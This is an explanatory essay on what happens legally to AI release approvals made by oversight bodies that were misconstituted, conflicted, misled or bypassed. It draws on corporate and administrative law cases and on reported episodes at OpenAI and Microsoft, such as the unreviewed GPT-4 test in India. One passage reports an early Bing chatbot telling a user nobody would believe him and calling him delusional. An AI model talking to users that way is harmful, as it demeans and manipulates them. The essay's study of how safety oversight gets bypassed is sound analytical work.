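# What happens to safety decisions made while an oversight body was compromised

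## Who approves an AI release, and where the power to approve comes from

Before an AI developer releases a powerful new model, a group usually has to agree that the model is safe enough. The group may be a committee of the company's board, a panel of senior staff, an outside certifier or a government agency. Any of these is an oversight body if it has the power to approve, restrict or stop a release. Most have rules about who may sit on them and how many members must take part, and people sometimes break those rules without anyone noticing until long after the vote.

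In a hypothetical case, a developer's bylaws require a safety committee of five, at least three of whom must have no other paid work for the company. In March the committee votes three to two to approve a new model. In September a journalist finds that one of the three outsiders, who voted yes, has held a consulting contract with the developer since January. The committee therefore had only two independent members when it voted. By now several million people use the model, and hospitals and banks have built software on it. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, but its safety has been shown only to the satisfaction of a committee whose membership violated the bylaws.

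The March approval could be valid, invalid from the start, or valid until someone with the right to object does so. Lawyers have defended all three answers for other kinds of decision-maker. Which answer fits here depends on what the committee decided and where it got the power to decide it.

### What a sign-off is

A sign-off is an oversight body's decision that a developer may release a model or put it to use, with or without conditions. Sign-offs for the strongest models come with conditions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing its most serious risks, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI first rated a model at the level above, "Critical", in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It judged that Astra, with the right tools, could find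 unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

A body can also delay approval or refuse it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from early 2025, describes a board committee that could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. Under the rules described there, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

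A badly constituted committee can approve an unsafe model, but it can also refuse a safe one, in which case the developer has the grievance. Cancelling an approval also cancels any conditions attached to it. If the committee in the invented case had approved the model on condition that a doctor check its output in hospitals, cancelling the whole approval would remove that requirement too.

It can also be unclear whose decision the sign-off was. Under the 2025 framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. If the advisory group turned out to have the wrong members, the right people would still have made the formal decision, but on flawed advice, which is a different and usually less serious defect. One model may also involve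 several decisions to examine, since OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

### Four sources of the power to approve

An oversight body can get its power from a statute, a company's charter or bylaws, a contract, or a policy the company adopted voluntarily. The source determines which law governs a defect and who may complain about it.

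Power under a *statute* comes from a legislature. The US Commerce Department, for example, controls exports under an act of Congress. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic, which took them out of public use. If the official who made such a decision held office improperly, constitutional and administrative law (the law on how agencies may use their powers) would govern how the defect is treated. The developer could go to court, and perhaps others directly harmed by the decision could too. Legislatures can also delegate approval to private bodies, as the EU does with the firms that certify certain products.

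A company's *charter or bylaws* set its internal rules, and a board acting under them can set up committees. OpenAI's board did so in May 2024, when it formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Corporate law governs such committees. Directors and shareholders can object to a defect, as can the state attorney general if the organization is a nonprofit. The invented case belongs in this group, so a hospital that uses the model would have trouble objecting to the committee's membership, however much it depends on the committee's judgment.

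A developer can promise by *contract* that a particular body will review its releases. A large customer or an investor might ask for this. The nearest public example is a pair of agreements from October 2025, in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware made oversight by OpenAI's safety committee a key part of the terms on which the company could restructure, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). A memorandum with a law-enforcement official may not strictly be a contract, but it resembles one in that the parties can hold each other to the terms and outsiders mostly cannot. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments might be "a really big deal" or just words on paper.

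A *voluntary policy* is the weakest of the four. The Safety Advisory Group gets its role from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a company can generally rewrite its own policy. Breaching the policy does not by itself give outsiders a legal claim. They need a law to base the claim on, such as a rule against misleading consumers or investors, or one of the recent state AI laws that require a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes.

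These sources can overlap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, tied one set of practices to California and EU law and left those that go beyond legal requirements in the Preparedness Framework. The same few people may therefore act under a legal duty in one part of a meeting and under company policy in the next. A lawyer challenging their vote has to work out whether the error was in applying the law or the company policy.

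### Whether US federal law requires approval

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute appears to require a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability. There is a voluntary scheme, but some recent uses of other powers cast doubt on whether it is fully voluntary.

The scheme comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The Director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with several other officials, then determines which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c),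 these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. On 26 June, while the controls were in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch of OpenAI's model.

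The Center for American Progress, a think tank that campaigns against much of the administration's policy, calls this a de facto licensing system without explicit statutory authority and sees a stark contradiction with section 3(c). The contradiction is less clear in law than in practice. Section 3(c) limits what one section of one order authorises, and export controls rest on a different power. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose market access for 18 days has good reason to treat the government's next request as more than a request. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to how the system determines who decides and by what rules.

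That complaint bears directly on compromised decisions, because an outsider who cannot read the rules cannot tell whether the right officials took part. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the administration had finished its framework in August but had not published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which is by the same author as the Center's article. Even the published rules give a developer little basis for a lawsuit. If the Director of the National Security Agency designated a model without consulting the officials listed in the order, the developer could not rely on the order itself in court, because under section 5(c) it creates no enforceable right against the United States. The developer would need a claim under a statute or the Constitution.

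In the United States, federal law currently does not generally require a developer to get a company sign-off before releasing a model. If a sign-off proves invalid, that does not make the release illegal under federal law. It puts the developer in breach of its bylaws, its promises or perhaps a state law, and those determine the consequences. Congress may change this. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

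### Void, voidable and quorum

Lawyers divide defective decisions into void and voidable. A *void* decision never had any legal effect. If a parking inspector signs a divorce decree, the couple are still married and need no court order to confirm it. A *voidable* decision has effect until someone entitled to object has it set aside. Suppose a director sells his own building to the company without telling the rest of the board that it is his. The company owns the building. Once it learns the truth, it can go to court to undo the sale, or it can decide the price was good and do nothing, in which case the sale stands.

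If the March approval in the invented case was void, the developer has been running an unapproved model for six months, and in theory anyone affected can point this out at any time. If it was voidable, the approval has been in effect throughout, and the developer can lose it only if the right person objects soon enough. Real courts use these labels less neatly, but a judge's choice between them can affect a good deal of money.

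A *quorum* is the smallest number of eligible members who must take part for a body to act. If a committee of five has a quorum of three and only two members attend, they can't decide anything, even if all five would have agreed. A quorum only governs attendance, so a body can meet it and still have the wrong members. In the invented case, all five members were present. Without the member who had the consulting contract, there would still have been four, enough for a quorum. But their votes split two against two, and a tie would normally not have approved the model.

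### What anyone can do about a defective decision

Once the defect comes to light, four responses are possible. The simplest is to let the decision stand, either because nobody entitled to object does so or because the law protects the decision despite the defect. The model stays in use, and nothing changes for the hospitals.

Another is ratification, in which a body with the power to make the decision adopts the defective decision as its own. The developer replaces the member who had the contract, and in October the new committee votes to adopt the old committee's March decision. This is quick, but it can be a mere formality if the new members only sign the old papers.

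A re-decision takes longer than a ratification. The new committee considers the merits afresh, with six months of evidence from actual use that the old committee could not have had, and it may reach the opposite decision. If the minutes record only "approved", an outsider may be unable to tell whether the committee re-decided or ratified.

Finally, a court or another body with authority can set the decision aside, so that it no longer has effect. A court can also order a stay, which suspends the decision while the case continues. If the decision is set aside, it may then be made again, since a developer that loses its approval will usually want another.

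The effect of setting aside an approval depends on whether the developer can still withdraw the model. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, and the Anthropic episode in June showed how fast that can happen. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, people hold copies of its parameters that nobody can recall, so a court could cancel the model's approval and change very little about who is using it.

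Courts developed most of this law for judges and prosecutors with faulty appointments and for company boards that broke their own rules. None appears to have ruled yet on an AI sign-off from a compromised body, so applying the law to one means arguing by analogy. The company cases apply fairly directly to a board's safety committee, because it is a board committee like any other. The cases about judges are a weaker analogy. A judgment mostly settles a dispute about past events between parties who had a chance to be heard, while a sign-off is closer to a forecast about harm to people who had no such chance, and that forecast matters for as long as the model runs. Courts protect old judgments partly because people have relied on them. The hospitals have relied on the March approval too, but they also need its forecast to be right.

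## The ways an oversight body can be compromised

A committee can be compromised because it has no right to make a decision or because its forecasts are worthless, and either problem can occur without the other.

An oversight body lacks *authority* when, under its rules, the people making a decision have no power to make it or are not properly convened. It lacks *reliable judgment* when something such as money, ignorance, false information or fear has impaired its members' ability to decide well. A lawyer can usually find a defect in authority by reading the bylaws, appointment papers and attendance list, without knowing anything about AI. Finding a defect in judgment requires examining how the members reached their decision, and sometimes the model itself.

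Whether an oversight body has valid authority is a separate question from whether its approval is good evidence of safety. Suppose a developer's bylaws require the full board to appoint the safety committee, but the chief executive, in a hurry, appoints a member herself. The new member is an independent specialist in biological weapons who reads every test report and argues for stricter safeguards. Her appointment is invalid, though her judgment may be the best on the committee. Suppose instead that the board appoints all five members correctly and all five attend, but the staff who tested the model leave out of their report the runs in which it helped to design a pathogen. The committee has full authority, but its approval is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

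These two committees need different remedies. Once the full board properly appoints the specialist, her committee can vote again that afternoon on the same evidence. A second vote on the same evidence would not help the other committee, because that evidence was wrong.

### Six defects

An *invalid appointment* means that someone served on the body without proper authority, for example because the wrong official chose them, a required confirmation never took place, or their term had run out. It implies nothing about how well they did the job.

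A *missing quorum or required seat* can compromise a body even when every member holds office properly. Either too few members take part, or nobody fills a seat that the rules reserve for a particular kind of member. If a committee of five must include a doctor and the doctor has resigned, the other four can meet a quorum of three and still lack the power to act. This is again a defect of authority, but without a doctor, the committee is also more likely to overlook a medical risk.

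A member has a *conflict of interest* when they stand to gain or lose from the decision, or have close ties to someone who does. Even a member who holds the seat validly and understands the evidence may not have weighed it fairly. Members can normally remove the problem by declaring the interest (disclosure) and taking no part in the decision (recusal), but the consultant in the invented case did neither. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, holds a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

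*Lack of required expertise or balance* is a defect of the group. Each member may be honest and properly appointed, but together they may know too little, or all come from one side of a question when the rules require a mix. If no rule requires expertise, its absence is a good reason to distrust a decision but seldom a legal ground for cancelling it. If a rule does require it, a court can step in. A US court suspended the votes of a federal vaccine committee in a dispute partly about whether its members had the right expertise.

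A body can also be *misled or bypassed*, even if its members have done nothing wrong. Someone gives it false or incomplete information, or goes ahead without asking it.

*Coercion* means that members vote as they do because someone threatens them, for example with dismissal or a lawsuit. Unlike a member with a conflict of interest, who may sincerely believe the convenient answer, a coerced member may know the right answer and vote against it. No clear case at an AI developer seems to be public. The nearest is the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, drawing on the Washington Post, describes safety staff who felt pressed to fit a new test for catastrophic risks into one week so that the company could keep its May launch date. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began.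 "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, an OpenAI spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. A company representative told the Post, in a report that the Sun Journal also ran, that the team had the full support of top executives.

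If the anonymous accounts are right, the episode was closer to a case of inadequate information than to coercion, because the leaders who approved the release had a week's worth of evidence on a question that staff thought needed longer. The tight deadline was not a threat, and it put pressure on the testers rather than on those leaders.

One set of facts can produce several defects. In the invented case, the consultant's contract was a conflict of interest and also left the committee short of its required membership. A challenger would probably argue the membership shortfall, because proving it would only require counting the members.

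### The Deployment Safety Board

The best-documented AI example of a bypassed body is the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that any model crossing an agreed capability threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or before either company built it into further products. The review included assessing what the model could do. Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

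The board's power came from an arrangement between two companies, and apparently not from a statute or OpenAI's bylaws. So if one company ignored the board, the obvious party to complain was the other company.

In a June 2024 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board then learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

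This account was second-hand, and Microsoft disputed it. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board", in the newspaper's words, had reviewed and approved it. That seems slightly at odds with Microsoft's own account, which dates the board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models they covered. Both can be true if the companies set up the process first and the board later. But two years after the event, it was still hard for an outsider to tell which body had the power of approval at the time.

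Shaw's denial has not held up. On 7 April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This settles which model Microsoft used, but it is not an admission that the test needed the board's approval. Still, it would be odd for a system designed to review models before their first release to exempt a test on members of the public.

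Reports from users in India give some idea of what a review might have considered. Fortune (2023) reported that months before the public launch, an early version of the chatbot told a user named Gupta, "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called the idea futile and Gupta delusional or paranoid. GPT-4 may not have written these replies, because Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. After a New York Times journalist had a similar conversation in February 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". If he was right, a review before the Indian test might have missed the problem, but a review between that test and the worldwide launch should have caught it if someone had given the reviewers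 Gupta's complaint.

OpenAI's board of directors also did not know about the test. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists this among Altman's failures to inform the board. But Madhyamam also reports that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. If so, Altman may not have known about it.

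Another episode in Hagey's account is harder to explain that way. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. If Hagey's account is right, the two bodies had different defects. The directors had full authority over OpenAI but had been misled about what the safety board had done. The safety board had never approved the other two enhancements.

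### Murati's testimony

A third episode came out on 6 May 2026, when the court in Musk's lawsuit played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Murati's evidence is stronger than Kokotajlo's because she was speaking under penalty of perjury about a conversation she had taken part in. She was also not clearly trying to ruin Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she accused Altman of telling different people opposite things, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors in 2023 to justify the firing more fully.

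The story has less support than its frequent repetition might suggest. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had included it in a memo to the independent directors before they fired Altman. He later testified that the information came from Murati, that he had not checked it with the company's lawyer, and that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had eventually gone through the board. Murati's evidence is about an attempted bypass, so the model may still have gone through. A false statement of this kind does not damage the review if the person who hears it checks it.

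Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses, including Murati, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, and asked whether Altman agreed. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." These answers do not address what he told Murati about the safety board. Her account fits an honest misunderstanding of the lawyers' advice as well as it fits a lie.

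Even if the lawyers had cleared the model, it would still matter whether they had the authority to do so. Lawyers can advise that a model falls below the threshold for review, but if it is above the threshold, their advice cannot replace the board's approval unless the two companies agreed that it could.

### Why a bypassed review leaves nothing to validate

An oversight body that has been deceived still makes a decision, with a vote, a date and perhaps a list of conditions. A court can treat that decision as voidable, and the members can look at the missing facts and choose to keep it. If someone bypasses the body, as happened with the Indian test, there is no sign-off for a court to void or for the members to keep.

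When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review, the board had made no decision that anyone could later ratify. Doctrines that protect the acts of a wrongly appointed official do not help either, because they require an official who acted. After learning of the test, the board could have reviewed GPT-4 and allowed the test to continue, but that would have been its first decision and would have applied only from that day. It could also have forgiven Microsoft for going ahead, but that would only have settled matters between Microsoft and OpenAI. A review before release is meant to look for dangers before the public is exposed to them, and people in India had already been using the model.

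Kokotajlo claims that the board knew and did nothing. In some areas of law, a body that knows about an act and stays silent can be taken to have accepted it. This is often fair for a contract, since a company that kept the goods should pay for them, but it makes less sense for a safety review. Silence may show that the members did not object, but not that they examined the model. The approval that Microsoft says it obtained in early 2023 covered a later release, so it is not evidence of that examination either.

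A complaint that an oversight body was bypassed also depends on whether a rule required the matter to go to that body. According to Khaleej Times, Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, said at Musk's trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". This was a bypass only if some rule required management to bring the release to the directors. Otherwise, it was poor communication about a decision that management was entitled to make.

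### When one member's conflict undoes the whole decision

When a member of an oversight body has a conflict of interest, colleagues without one have often voted the same way. Courts have had to decide whether those colleagues' votes are enough for the decision to stand. The leading English case began when Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, was arrested in London in October 1998. Spain wanted to try him for torture and other crimes, but he argued that he was immune as a former head of state. On 25 November the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled against him by three votes to two.

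Amnesty International had argued against Pinochet's immunity in the case. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, was an unpaid director and the chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled. He had not told the parties. In December 1998 five other Law Lords unanimously set the ruling aside, and published their reasons in January 1999. The judgment is known as *Pinochet (No 2)*.

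Nobody alleged that Lord Hoffmann had actually been biased, and the judges did not try to find out whether he had been. English law already disqualified a judge automatically for being a party to the case or having money at stake in it. The Law Lords extended this rule to a judge who is closely involved with a party in promoting the same cause. Once Lord Hoffmann's link to the party was proved, he was automatically disqualified and the ruling was set aside. He could have avoided this by disclosing the link before the hearing, when Pinochet could have objected or agreed to let him sit.

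In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which a judge's disputed vote had not been decisive. In the 1980s Ronald Castille, then the district attorney of Philadelphia, had approved a prosecutor's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. A jury sentenced Williams to death. In 2012 a state court found that the prosecution had withheld evidence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The state appealed to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, where Castille was by then chief justice. He refused to step aside, and the court restored the death sentence.

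The US Supreme Court threw out that ruling by five votes to three. It held that a judge who had a significant, personal part as a prosecutor in a critical decision in a case may not later judge that case. It also held that Castille's participation was a *structural error*, which means that a court does not ask whether the mistake changed the result. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that judges on a panel deliberate in private and try to persuade one another. A comfortable win for the disqualified judge's side may only mean that he persuaded the others, and discounting his vote afterwards would not remove any influence he had on theirs.

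A serious objection is that this cancels decisions over harmless errors. If the six people with no conflict would have reached the same result alone, cancelling their decision imposes a delay and a second hearing on everyone, including a winning side that did nothing wrong. It also gives the losing side a reason to search the judges' pasts for old connections. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting in *Williams*, doubted that there was a real risk of bias at all, because Castille's decision to seek the death penalty concerned a different question from the one before the court nearly thirty years later.

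Seven Law Lords reheard the Pinochet appeal and in March 1999 rejected his claim to immunity by six to one, leaving the main result of the first hearing unchanged. But they also held that he could be extradited only for a much smaller set of crimes, mostly torture after late 1988. That change came from a legal argument that had played little part in the first hearing, not from Lord Hoffmann's absence. A second hearing can improve a decision for reasons unrelated to the defect that led to it, which supports holding second hearings but gives little support to automatic disqualification.

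The majority's reasoning in *Williams* seems right for a group that talks before it votes and keeps no record of the discussion. Nobody can show that the error was harmless, and the person best placed to prevent it stayed silent. The reasoning is weaker where the other members put their views in writing before they meet. If four members of a safety committee had each recorded a "yes" and their reasons before the consultant spoke, a reviewer could check whether any of them had changed their minds.

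Neither case binds a company's safety committee, because both concern courts, which hold their members to stricter standards than most committees do. In the invented example, the developer could not argue that the error was harmless anyway, because the consultant's vote decided the result.

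## The de facto officer doctrine: why acts of wrongly appointed officials often stand

The judges in the Pinochet and Williams cases held their posts properly but should not have heard those particular appeals. Courts are often more forgiving when an official was fit to decide and only the appointment was defective. In *Nofire v. United States* (1897), the US Supreme Court held that a defect in the appointment of the clerk who signed a marriage license did not invalidate the marriage.

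That result follows from the de facto officer doctrine, which makes the acts of a de facto officer bind the public as if a lawful officer had performed them. A *de facto* officer holds an office under apparent authority despite a defective appointment, while a *de jure* officer holds it by right. A court can still remove a de facto officer, who also cannot claim the fees of the office. The doctrine cures only defects in how someone came to hold the office, so it never gives a wrongly appointed official more power than a properly appointed one would have had.

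### The four conditions

The classic American account of the doctrine is in the Connecticut Supreme Court's 1871 decision in *State v. Carroll*. Connecticut's constitution required the legislature to elect judges, but a statute let the clerk of a city court call in a justice of the peace when the judge was ill or away. A clerk called in a Mr. Morse, and the defendant, Anthony Carroll, argued that Morse had no lawful power to judge him. The court upheld Morse's judgment and saw no need to decide whether the statute was constitutional, because Morse was a de facto judge either way.

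The first of the doctrine's four conditions is that the office legally exists, since nobody can wrongly occupy a seat on a court that does not exist.

The official must also possess the office, which means openly doing the job. A New York court said in 1830 that a single official act, or even several, might not be enough. Possession is also hard to establish if the rightful holder is still in place. In an English case of 1431 about a disputed abbey, Chief Justice Babington said a deed signed by a wrongly installed abbot or parson was valid if the post had been vacant, but void if someone already held it lawfully, because the newcomer was then a usurper. Lawyers still cite the case as the origin of the doctrine, although the Connecticut court noted that nobody knows for certain whether the judges ever decided it.

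Apparent authority, which lawyers call "color" of title, can have several sources. An official may have a valid appointment but have forgotten to take the oath. The appointment may be void because the official was ineligible or the wrong body made it, as long as the public did not know of the defect. The appointment may also rest on a statute that no court has yet found unconstitutional. Reputation alone can be enough. In North Carolina, voters elected a register of deeds to a four-year term in 1829, and he was still recording deeds in 1843. A court upheld an entry he made after his term had ended because the authorities had let him act publicly as register for so long.

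Finally, the public must have been relying on the official. Nobody has to prove that they checked the appointment, since the rule exists to spare them from checking. But according to *Carroll*, the protection ends in civil cases once the people dealing with the official know of the defect. An English court had applied that idea in 1805 to a deputy registrar who kept working after the registrar he served had died. His acts were valid only until people knew of the death.

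### An office that never existed

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) on the first condition. In March 1867, Tennessee's legislature transferred the powers of Shelby County's governing court from elected justices of the peace to a new board of commissioners. Within a month, some of the justices sued the commissioners as usurpers. While that case was on appeal, the board bought $300,000 of railroad stock and paid for it with county bonds. Tennessee's highest court held in 1871 that the legislature could not replace the justices in this way and that the board had never lawfully existed. Norton, who held 29 of the bonds, sued the county for payment and lost.

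Justice Field reasoned that there can be no officer, even a de facto one, without an office. An unconstitutional act, he wrote, is "as inoperative as though it had never been passed." The Court held that the county's payments of interest and part of the principal had not validated the bonds. It suggested, however, that the county might have to return or pay for the railroad stock if the county still had it.

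*Norton* therefore distinguishes a defective appointment to a real office from an appointment to an office the law never created. Norton's lawyers had relied on *Carroll*, which protected people appointed under unconstitutional statutes. Field answered that *Carroll* meant statutes that choose who fills an existing office, not statutes that create one. His reading fits the earlier cases the Connecticut court discussed, but it fits poorly with that court's statement that even a law "which creates an office" has the force of law until a court sets it aside.

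The distinction is also hard to defend on grounds of reliance. The bonds carried the county court's seal and cited acts of the legislature, and an unlawful office was as hard for a buyer to detect as an unlawful appointment. The better defense is that the justices had never given up their posts and had sued before the board issued any bonds. Upholding the board's acts would have meant recognizing two bodies with the same power, which was Babington's objection to the second abbot. That defense is weaker when an unlawful body takes on work that nobody else was doing, as a new AI regulator might.

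### Testing the reasons for the doctrine

Courts rely on three premises, and each supports something narrower than the full doctrine.

The first reason is that people have to rely on officials whose appointments they cannot check. This is plainly true of a couple getting married, but less true of a large company that deals with one regulator and employs lawyers to read that regulator's governing statute. Reliance is also a reason to uphold an act in favor of the people who depended on it, but not against someone it harmed, such as a prisoner whose appeal failed before an invalid panel.

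The second premise is that orderly government requires people to obey officials until a proper procedure removes them. If everyone could ignore an inspector whose appointment they doubted, inspections would stop. But even if people must obey an inspector's order while the appointment is in doubt, it does not follow that the order must stand after a court finds the appointment invalid.

The third argument for the doctrine is that without it, old decisions would face endless legal challenges. Courts often quote a legal encyclopedia that traces the doctrine to "the fear of the chaos" that repeated lawsuits would cause. The amount of chaos depends on how many decisions are at stake, which may be thousands for a clerk who signed licenses but only a handful for a panel of judges that heard appeals. Courts can also prevent a flood of claims by rejecting late objections while still hearing prompt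 ones.

An AI regulator that approves a dozen models a year makes few decisions for anyone to challenge, so the fear of endless litigation is a weak reason to let them stand. But millions of people might use each of those models, which makes the argument from reliance unusually strong.

### Where courts have refused it

James Ryder, the challenger in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ryder v. United States* (1995), had objected promptly to the appointment of two of his judges. A court-martial had convicted Ryder, an enlisted member of the Coast Guard, of drug offenses. Two of the three judges on his appeal panel were civilians appointed by the general counsel of the Department of Transportation. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only the President, a court or the head of a department could appoint them. Ryder raised this when he asked the same judges to rehear his case, and they rejected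 his objection. The highest military court later agreed that the appointments were invalid but upheld his conviction, treating the two judges as de facto officers.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed and gave Ryder a new hearing. It had upheld convictions under the doctrine in three cases from the 1890s, but those defendants had not objected in time, and two of the cases involved sitting judges whom a senior judge had assigned to another district. Under *Ryder*, someone who makes a timely constitutional challenge to the appointment of the officer judging their case is entitled to a ruling on it and to appropriate relief. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would have little incentive to raise such challenges.

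The government also argued that the highest military court, whose members held office properly, had cured the defect by reviewing the case. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the lower court could reweigh the facts and change the sentence, while the higher court had much narrower powers. By the same reasoning, a valid board that only checks whether a defective safety committee followed its procedures has not replaced the committee's judgment about the model with its own.

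Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in one respect in *Nguyen v. United States* (2003). Two men convicted of drug offenses in Guam had appealed to a panel of three judges. Two of the judges were federal appeals judges with life tenure. The third, the chief judge of the federal court in the Northern Mariana Islands, served a ten-year term and could not legally sit on the panel. Neither man objected until he asked the Supreme Court to take his case. The panel had been unanimous, and two qualified judges would normally have made a quorum.

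The Court still sent the appeals back to a properly composed panel, by five votes to four. It said the doctrine typically covers a "merely technical" defect, whereas this defect breached a statute expressing an important policy about who may judge federal appeals. Having a quorum did not save the panel's decisions, because the law required a panel of three to begin with, and two judges probably could not have formed one by themselves. A regulator that must have a certain mix of members could face the same argument, even if enough qualified members had voted yes.

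*Nguyen* gives little guidance on which statutory rules count as technical. One of the convictions the Court let stand in the 1890s also involved a judge sitting where a statute arguably did not allow him to sit. The difference from *Nguyen* may be that he was at least the right kind of judge. A lawyer advising a regulator could not easily predict how a court would treat, say, a rule that one member must be a doctor.

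### The Puerto Rico oversight board

The largest recent dispute over the doctrine concerned the Financial Oversight and Management Board, which Congress created in 2016 to deal with Puerto Rico's debt crisis. President Obama appointed its seven members that August without a Senate vote, choosing six of them from lists supplied by congressional leaders. In May 2017 the board began a form of bankruptcy for Puerto Rico. In August, Aurelius, an investment firm, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the appointments violated the Appointments Clause. A union of electricity workers also challenged the board.

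On 15 February 2019 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the appointments were unconstitutional but refused to undo what the board had done. It cited the board's good faith and the possibly thousands of innocent people who had relied on its decisions. It also delayed the effect of its ruling so that the President and Senate could correct the appointments, and the board kept working in the meantime. The dispute then went to the Supreme Court.

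The COFINA Senior Bondholders' Coalition (2019), a group of investment funds, reported that a settlement had replaced about $17 billion of old bonds with about $12 billion of new ones three days before the First Circuit ruled. By September, investors had traded the new bonds more than 85,000 times. The funds had held billions of dollars of these bonds and wanted the settlement to survive, but cancelling it would also have hurt people who bought the bonds later. The figures are less decisive than they look, because Aurelius had filed its challenge 18 months before the new bonds existed, which gave buyers some warning, and had promised not to seek a remedy that would undermine the settlement.

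The federal government defended the appointments and argued that the board's acts should stand even if the appointments were invalid. The Department of Justice's *Reply and Response Brief for the United States* said that a court can bar an official from continuing in office without cancelling everything the official has done. According to the department, courts in 48 states had accepted that the doctrine could cover unconstitutional appointments. It also relied on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court found the appointments to the Federal Election Commission unconstitutional but gave the commission's past acts "de facto validity." The bondholders added that cancelling the acts of an executive body can disrupt a whole economy, while cancelling a judge's decisions usually disturbs only a few cases. In *Ryder*, the defect affected between 7 and 10 pending appeals.

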